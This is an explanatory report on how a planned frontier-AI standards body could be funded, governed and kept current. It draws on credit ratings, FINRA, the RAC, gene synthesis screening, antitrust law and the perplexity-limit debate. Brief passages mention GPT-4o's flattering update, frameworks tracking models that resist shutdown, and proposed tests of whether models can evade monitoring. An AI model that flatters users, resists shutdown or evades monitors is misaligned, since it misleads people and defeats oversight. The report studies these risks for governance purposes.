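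3. Legitimacy. Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that the industry funds. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
4. Access and talent. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and employ most of the experts.
5. Measurement. There is no settled science of testing frontier models. Results often come without any statement of how uncertain they are, and a model can change after it passes.

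Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST, the federal standards agency, so they knew the government's side of the work well. Their main recommendation was to split the body's work into three parts, with separate organisations and separate funding:

| Function | The work | Who pays | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only funders outside the AI industry | Not named |
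| Infrastructure | Build and maintain testing tools that all evaluators share | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks |
| Evaluation | Test the models | Not specified, but separate from the other two | Institutions with a public purpose, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group |

In a test for biological misuse, the specification would state how much a model may improve a novice's chances of growing a dangerous virus. The companies would pay for the secure computers and software, and RAND, say, would run the test and report the result. If an angry company stopped paying for the computers, the test might run late, but the company would have no say over the pass mark.

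Nguyen and colleagues also wanted each company to promise money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the company uses only internally. To keep the government at a distance too, they proposed that a small group with security clearances tell the test designers about current threats but not write the tests. The public would see unclassified ratings, developers would get confidential findings, and only people who needed classified details would receive them.

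The weak point is the "neutral" money for specifications. If Congress provided it, the writers would depend on politicians. Private donors are often less neutral than they look. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety research, both invested early in Anthropic. The companies would also keep some influence through the tools, because evaluators tend to measure what their software makes easy to measure. Separation is still a clear improvement on one organisation that takes the industry's money, sets the pass mark and runs the test.

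### Ratings paid for by the issuer

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the closest parallel to developers funding their own evaluators is the credit rating. An agency such as Moody's grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it. Investors paid for these ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. A borrower that expects a poor grade can take its business to another agency, so each agency has a reason to grade generously.

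During the American housing boom, credit rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the downgrades don't prove that the issuers' payments to the agencies were to blame.

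Better evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's started charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's started in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one charging companies. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

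The comparison with credit ratings fits some AI proposals better than others. If a single authority collected an annual contribution from every developer, no developer could switch to a more lenient one, although it could still threaten to leave. The Joint Commitment is much closer to the credit-rating system, because each company hires its own auditor. An authority that certified auditors but let developers choose among them would have the same problem, since the strictest auditor would probably get the least work.

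An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to use an industry's money without giving it that choice. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

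Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several rules at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat has pollution auditors, and a developer might reasonably object to a particular one on security grounds. But it would be easy enough to set up a fund that assigned one of four or five approved evaluators to each release.

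### Whether public governors stay independent

FINRA's money comes from the industry, so it relies on the makeup of its board to protect its judgement, and public governors must outnumber industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues report a concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests can change over time until the board as a whole pays less attention to the public.

Under FINRA's by-laws, the board could fill up with people the industry finds agreeable without anyone breaking a rule. A governor who worked for a broker in the past year counts as an industry governor, so a former executive may qualify for a public seat fairly soon after leaving. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends.

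It is hard to tell whether that has happened. FINRA publishes summaries of its board meetings but not how each governor voted, so outsiders cannot check whether the public governors ever outvote the industry. The SEC's reforms after the Nasdaq scandal combined more outside seats with more spending on enforcement, so nobody can say how much the seats contributed.

An AI body would need a wider definition of an industry tie. A professor who has never worked for a developer may own its shares, advise it for a fee or depend on its free computing credits for research. Requiring a one-year gap after leaving a developer would also do little about someone who still holds millions of dollars in its stock. The body could require its public members to sell such holdings, and it could publish how each member voted.

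### Google's council, Access Now and Meta's Oversight Board

Choosing members is difficult even when they have no power. In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

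A body that advises a company on politically sensitive questions may well need conservatives, so appointing one was not obviously a mistake. But Google alone had picked all eight members. No outside group had agreed to the balance of members, so nobody except Google had a reason to defend it, and Google could end the council just by announcing it in a blog post. A body with its own constitution and several appointing organisations would have been harder for Google to abandon.

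Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 for a different reason. The digital rights group had a seat but felt it had little influence, and it wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It also complained that the member companies had not changed their attitudes, and it pointed to a growing disagreement over facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which it wanted to ban. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the Partnership's founding companies, had sold facial recognition software.

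A group that joins such a body lends the body some of its reputation. If the body ignores the group, a public resignation may be the only penalty the group can impose. Equal numbers of seats for companies and other groups would not have changed that, because the companies could still have done what they liked outside the body. If companies had been required to answer each recommendation in writing, Access Now's supporters could at least have seen what it was achieving.

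Meta went further to protect its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money, so Meta cannot cut the board's pay after an unwelcome ruling. The board can also overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company had been wrong to make it indefinite.

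The trust could not protect the board's access to information. While considering Trump's case, the board asked about Facebook's cross-check programme, which gave prominent users' posts an extra review before removing them. Facebook told the board that the programme affected only a "small number" of decisions. The *Wall Street Journal* later revealed that the programme had covered millions of users, and the board complained in October 2021 that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. An AI body with a similar trust would be safer from budget cuts, but a developer could still mislead it about a model.

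Some people doubt that the new authority is a serious attempt to solve these problems. According to 李, a person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions mainly to answer public concern. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn't in the Room* (Austin, 2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making the important decisions in private. It cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The poll is good evidence of public worry but weaker evidence for any particular kind of board, and respondents might disagree about who should represent them.

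Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, and protect funding for assessments of matters such as privacy. This would help the board address questions that security experts might never ask. The broader membership would also slow the board down and make secrets harder to keep, so it is better suited to the group that writes specifications than to the one that handles a dangerous finding.

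### How the definition of "frontier" decides who is bound

Whoever defines the frontier also decides which companies have to follow the rules. Suppose the leading models of five developers score 90, 88, 86, 79 and 78 on an authority's benchmark. The authority would oversee three companies if it set the threshold at 80, and all five if it set it at 75. With the threshold at 80, the developer with 79 points might be glad to avoid paying for testing, but when its next model scores 82, it will have to meet rules that its three strongest competitors wrote.

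Meta may be in roughly that position, since the working group expects to leave it and many open-model developers out of the authority's first round. Excluding them from testing is defensible if their models are weaker, but excluding them from drafting is much harder to justify, because some technical choices could decide whether open weights are possible at all. For example, no open-weight developer could meet a seemingly reasonable rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model. The authority could avoid this by publishing its drafts for comment and giving developers below the threshold a place on its technical committees.

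Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of strong models, which American companies can then run on their own servers. The authority has no contract with these developers and no obvious way to get one. It could still download and test their models without permission, so it would be more independent of them than of its own founders. It could publish its findings, but it could not make the developers fix anything or recall the weights. If Congress later required models to pass a test before deployment, American companies that host these models would be affected first.

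Chinese companies do not reject safety standards altogether. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul Commitments, and in December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had drafted. An American authority might get further by seeking common tests with that alliance than by asking Chinese developers to join a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic control.

Established companies have used standards to keep competitors out. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, learned that a private fire safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. They argued that plastic was unsafe in a fire, which some of them may have believed, and recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of plastic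 conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company behind the campaign could be liable under competition law.

a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, warned US competition agencies that large firms could abuse standard-setting in this way to exclude smaller ones. It has a financial interest in the point, but the conduit case shows that the danger is real. Critics in government have taken up the same charge. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes how AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow development together.

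### What competition law lets rivals agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit production, as illegal "per se", which means they accept no justification for them.

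Most of what a standards body does would probably fall under the rule of reason. The risk rises as companies give up more of their freedom to decide alone:

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak or an accident | Usually low | Everyone can fix the problem, as long as nobody discusses prices or launch plans |
| Write a safety test that any developer may use | Usually low | Each company still decides what to release and when |
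| Adopt a standard that shuts out a competitor without good reason | Higher | The standard may reduce competition more than it improves safety |
| Decide separately to delay a model | Low | There is no agreement |
| Agree with one another to delay models | High | A court may see a limit on production, which is illegal per se |
| Delay because a statute requires it | Very low | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

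Suppose three developers agree to use the same 30-day biological test. If each can still release its model whatever the others do, they have agreed on a way to measure danger. If they also agree that none of them will release anything until all three have passed, they have agreed to keep products off the market.

Good intentions might not make the second agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks that a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but that a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against testing this in court. A company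 that loses can owe three times the damage it caused.

The companies would like an arrangement in which they never make promises directly to one another. Alaga and Schuett looked for one in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. They favoured a version in which every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor tells the others when to stop. They hoped that using a third party would avoid some of the problems with competition law.

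Felstead considers the auditor version easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett noticed a practical flaw in the auditor version as well. If developers used several auditors, a developer that was falling behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

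On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would leave subscribers with worse products. The public statements are fairly weak evidence of a deal, since each executive could have reached the same opinion independently. But the suit shows that even talking about a slowdown can quickly lead to legal costs.

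Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both may be right, because the companies could start on shared tests now but would need much more protection for a joint delay. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, sides with Altman on shared tests. He argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

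The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some antitrust protection. It puts joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend the act to allow temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a plan before they carry it out. A favourable reply would reassure them that the department is unlikely to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could.

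The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have been considering new ones. The old guidelines treated many joint projects as legally safe if the partners had no more than 20% of the market between them. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, wants that rule back, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) also regret its loss. The rule would help start-ups more than the planned authority, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together almost certainly have more than 20% of any market that a court would consider. ICLE's other suggestion, to treat joint safety standards favourably if they stay open to everyone and do not discriminate, would be more useful to the authority.

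Opponents think companies can use safety to hide ordinary collusion. American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) warned that some joint projects are a cover for price-fixing and that courts may judge them too leniently. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, though, because a company could want binding rules and still need permission to cooperate until Congress passes them.

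A narrow exemption with a public supervisor would answer much of the criticism, though many competition lawyers would prefer no exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of unnamed experts, most opposed an exemption but several wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber selected the experts and gave no totals, so the survey is only a rough indication of expert opinion. Still, the experts' preference makes sense for the planned authority, which could do nearly all its work without dealing with release dates.

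### Whether developers should have votes

Developers can fairly object that a board without them would lack the expertise to do its job. Outsiders might demand a test that no model could pass, or miss a danger that engineers in the industry have been discussing for months. That is why Liang and colleagues wanted some developers on their review board. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the companies employ much of the talent, and propose that they lend engineers to build the shared tools.

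But a developer can supply knowledge without voting. Its engineers can draft tests, point out mistakes and answer the board's questions at meetings. INPO, for example, borrows inspectors from other power companies. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, under which a member leaves the room when the board discusses her own company, would not be enough for AI. There are so few frontier developers that the members from other developers would be voting on a direct competitor's product. They might be too harsh because their companies want its customers, or too lenient because their own models will be judged next.

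It therefore seems best to let developers help design the tests, while people without a financial interest set the pass marks and vote on the results. These voters will sometimes misunderstand the evidence, but they can reduce that risk by publishing their reasons and letting developers appeal on technical grounds.

An experiment like the one with factories in Gujarat could test whether dependence on companies distorts an AI body's judgement. For each of the next 20 frontier releases, the developer could choose and pay one evaluator, while a central fund assigned another at random. Both would get the same model for the same time and submit their findings before seeing each other's. If the chosen evaluators regularly reported fewer serious problems, and later incidents showed that the assigned ones had been right, that would be strong evidence of the companies' influence. Critics would have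 less reason to worry about who pays if the reports were similar.

That experiment would test the evaluators, not the board that sets the pass marks. The most useful evidence about the board would be what happens after it fails a model from one of its largest funders. Outsiders would need to know whether the threshold moved, whether the company's next contribution shrank, and whether the evaluators got as much time with the company's next model. A body could promise now to publish this information.

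## How standards are kept up to date and bodies kept alive

A body that gives a failing grade to its largest funder's model may lose the money it needs to stay open. A body can also go on meeting for years after companies have begun to ignore its rules. Rules can also stay in use after the body that drafted them has lost its role. American universities still follow genetic engineering rules that a federal committee first drafted in the 1970s, although the government ended that committee's role in 2019.

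Whether a body still has money, staff and members is a separate question from whether its standard still guides anyone's conduct. One way to check the second is to imagine that the standard disappeared. If some developers would test less or release sooner, it still matters. If nobody would act differently, companies either follow it out of habit or were already ignoring it.

### What keeps shared rules going

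Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wanted to know why some communities keep shared rules going for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared groups that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. Some had ruined what they shared. Others, such as the farmers who irrigate the land around Valencia in Spain, had managed it successfully for more than 500 years. Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have. Six of them apply most directly to a standards body:

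- Clear membership. Everyone knows whom the rules bind.
- A say for those bound. Most people who have to follow a rule can take part in changing it.
- Monitoring. Somebody checks what members do, and that person belongs to the group or answers to it.
- Graduated penalties. A first small breach costs little, and repeated or serious ones cost more.
- Cheap dispute settlement. Valencia's water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, hears farmers without lawyers and decides on the spot.
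- Outside recognition. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules.

Graduated penalties are useful because even loyal members sometimes break rules, and a body whose only penalty is expulsion will hardly ever use it. A farmer might take water out of turn in a drought, and a small fine gets him to follow the rules again without turning him against the group. Similarly, a developer that filed a safety report two days late might get a public notice, while one that sent reviewers the wrong model might have to pay a fine and repeat the test.

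A 2010 review of 91 studies, by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás, found good support for Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. But most of that evidence comes from small groups that were protecting their own livelihoods. AI models change faster than a pasture does, and their developers' mistakes can hurt people who have no say in the rules.

Existing and planned AI bodies have some of these features:

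| Condition | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Yes | Yes, though anyone may use its guidance | Undecided beyond the three founders |
| A say for those bound | Yes, one board seat per company | Partly; one civil society member left because it had little influence | Yes for the founders, undecided for others |
| Monitoring | No published checks after admission | No checks on who follows the guidance | Planned, through outside tests and approved auditors |
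| Graduated penalties | None published | None published | Not set out |
| Cheap dispute settlement | None published | None published | Not set out |
| Outside recognition | No legal powers, but a founding member of a US government consortium on AI safety | No legal powers | Encouragement from the White House, but no legal status |

Companies have been quickest to agree on who can be a member and slowest to agree on what happens when a member breaks a rule. The nuclear industry's peer reviewers have nearly everything on the list, and a regulator backs them.

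### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

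About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they recommended matching the precautions to each experiment's supposed risk. Physical precautions included sealed laboratories, and biological ones included bacteria too weak to survive outside. Fredrickson, the NIH's director, had to turn the meeting's conclusions into rules. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he remembered the meeting as exciting and confusing. The RAC held its first meeting straight afterwards and drafted guidelines, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976 after public comment. The guidelines banned some experiments completely. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH money for this research, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them.

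The NIH then relaxed the rules several times:

1. In December 1978 it lowered the precautions for many experiments and exempted others. It also enlarged the committee to include more people from outside the field.
2. In 1980 and 1981 it allowed most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* under ordinary conditions, and then exempted most of it.
3. In 1981 two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee decided against that, and a simpler but still mandatory version followed in April 1982.

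These changes followed the evidence. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain could not easily become a germ that causes epidemics, and tests on mice two years later also pointed to a low risk. Politics also helped, because members of Congress had been considering a law and the committee's wider membership made it easier for them to leave the committee in charge.

With its original job largely done, the RAC began reviewing human gene therapy, a field that had already had one scandal. According to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), an American researcher carried out the first human gene transfer experiments in Italy and Israel in 1980. He was later censured for misleading regulators, and the NIH stopped funding him. The committee discussed proposed trials in public during the 1980s and 1990s. In 1997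 the NIH took away its power to approve trials, so it could only advise on them.

Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the NIH checked similar trials, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them to the NIH as required, even though the reporting rule had existed for years.

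Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop a trial, increased its own supervision. According to the NIH, the committee had historically reviewed in public about 20% of the gene therapy protocols that went to local biosafety committees, but only 1% qualified for review after the NIH narrowed the criteria in 2016. In August 2018 the NIH proposed ending these reviews because they duplicated the FDA's work. After taking comments for 60 days, it ended the reviews in April 2019, renamed the committee and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging biotechnologies.

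People disagreed about whether this was a success. James Wilson, who had headed the institute that ran Gelsinger's trial, wrote an editorial titled "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done" (Medical Xpress, 2018). Gelsinger's father had asked the NIH to keep the committee. Hammond (2020) argued in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, a briefing for an advocacy group, that the change left local committees as the first and last check on almost every genetic engineering experiment. These committees consist mostly of the researchers' own colleagues, and a worried member could no longer appeal to a national body. Hammond added that the NIH had never cut off an institution's funding for this research, even when a local committee had not met for years.

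The NIH's argument was good for gene therapy, because the FDA has much stronger powers, but weaker for experiments that never involve a patient, because the FDA doesn't review those. The NIH pointed out that local committees could still bring in outside experts and read the minutes of old RAC meetings, though both would help less with new problems than with familiar ones.

The RAC lasted more than 40 years mainly because the NIH controlled money that scientists needed, and because the committee kept changing the rules as the evidence changed. No single funder has that power over frontier AI developers. The RAC could loosen its rules because experience mostly showed that recombinant DNA was less dangerous than people had feared. The evidence on AI may instead show growing danger, since each new generation of models can do more than the last, so an AI body also has to be able to tighten its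 rules quickly.

### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

Some companies make DNA to order, so somebody could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus by post. In 2006 the *Guardian* bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA to show how easy this was. Five of these companies set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. They said they together had about 80% of the world's gene-making capacity.

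Members follow a common screening protocol. Software compares each order with a database of dangerous genes, and a biologist examines any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether there is a good reason for the order. It can alert the authorities or refuse to sell, and it keeps its records for at least eight years.

The consortium published the second version of the protocol in 2017 and the third in 2024. Those are long intervals for a field in which prices and techniques changed quickly. In 2010 the US government recommended screening pieces of 200 letters or more, and in 2023 it asked companies to work towards screening pieces as short as 50. By then, a skilled person could assemble a virus from fragments too short to be covered by the 2010 recommendation.

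Individual parts of the system can change much faster than the protocol. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. They privately warned the software's makers, who updated most of the programs before the study appeared, without needing a new edition of the protocol. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

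Non-members are a harder problem. Screening costs money because biologists have to check false alarms, so a company outside the consortium can charge less by not screening. If members make 80% of the world's synthetic genes, a criminal can order from the companies that make the other 20%. Membership doesn't guarantee effective screening either. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including consortium members, and 36 sent them.

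A standard can work as written and still not address the risk people worry about. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had used private money to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The DNA came from GeneArt, one of the consortium's founders. The scientists were legitimate customers, so they could pass the check, but nobody in the process had the job of deciding whether the experiment was a good idea. Hammond notes that US reviewers of dangerous virus research also had no authority over privately funded work.

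In 2024 the US government tried to deal with non-members through their customers, by requiring scientists with federal grants to buy DNA only from companies that screened it. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The approach is still promising for AI, because a hospital or government department could refuse to buy a model that had not met a standard. However, it would not stop a criminal from using model weights that can be downloaded for free.

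### Why AI standards age quickly

A benchmark stops being useful when nearly every strong model gets nearly everything right. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. If a body had defined a frontier model in 2023 as one that scored above 85%, the definition would have covered GPT-4, but two years later it would also have covered many cheaper models and would not have shown which of them was the most dangerous.

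Models also change after they pass a test, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people were using. The model's answers became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. The Partnership on AI advises a fresh review after a major update, but small updates can matter too. A body could require a short set of tests after every update, and the full set only if the short-test results changed by more than an agreed amount.

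A threshold can stop serving its purpose even if nobody changes the model. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The company still has duties under the act if it has trained any model above the threshold. But the act's rules for each new frontier model might not apply to some of the strongest models in the world, depending on how the company counted the computation used in later training. The act's yearly review gives California's officials a chance to correct this.

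### The perplexity exchange

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that might last longer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for N tokens, then:

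loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens on average. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If it gave each token a probability of 1, its perplexity would be 1.

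Pachocki expected powerful new abilities to appear when models reached a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, a perplexity of about 2. Nobody knew what those abilities would be, so tests for them might not exist yet. Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring their models, such as replacing the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

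Perplexity is attractive to a standards body because it doesn't rely on a fixed set of questions that models can exhaust. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also depends less on how efficiently a company trains its models than computing power does.

Comparing companies is harder, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each give a certain word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 4. A model that splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so it wrongly appears much better. Calculating perplexity per character instead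 of per token removes most of this difference, and OpenAI's staff quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard. But someone still has to choose the adjustment and the text used to test every model.

Companies could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

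The most important objection concerns what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good results, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the original loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made this the centre of his reply on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss had serious drawbacks. Faisal reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

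| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

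The best estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss comes from models with public weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 of these models, released over 18 months, and adjusted for their different tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov was unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A limit would also give companies a new reason to work on whatever it left out.

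Kaplan wanted three measures instead of one: a capability score after all training, tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures cover more of what matters, but the capability score brings back the old problem that benchmarks become less useful over time. The third measure hardly exists yet. Tracking perplexity as well would be sensible, because a company would find it harder to manipulate all the measures at once. Larsen and colleagues thought that even the simple limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They also wanted restrictions on research into better training methods, because otherwise companies could save up discoveries and use them as soon as the limit was lifted.

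Within two weeks the two companies and their critics had found most of the proposal's faults, much faster than a formal committee would have. But nobody had the job of turning those criticisms into a second draft. OpenAI did not name anyone to judge compliance, and each company still measures loss on its own text. A standing body could keep a secret collection of new text, publish comparable scores and replace the collection when it leaked.

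### How companies revise their own promises

While outsiders debate common limits, each developer can change its own safety framework at any time, making it stricter or looser. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded the list of dangers it watches for to include harmful manipulation and the risk that a model might resist being shut down. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its definition of the insiders it had to protect its models from, about a week before it released the first model that had to meet that security requirement.

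Several frameworks now depend on what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

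Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped an unconditional promise. The original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors were racing ahead. The company would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

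This argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company follows it, standards can fall without anyone admitting to having lowered them. Suppose three companies each promise 30 days of testing "unless a rival does less". One breaks its promise and releases a model after ten days, perhaps because it expects the others to do the same. The second then cuts its own testing to 12 days, and the third sees two rivals below 30 and cuts its testing too, both without breaking their promises.

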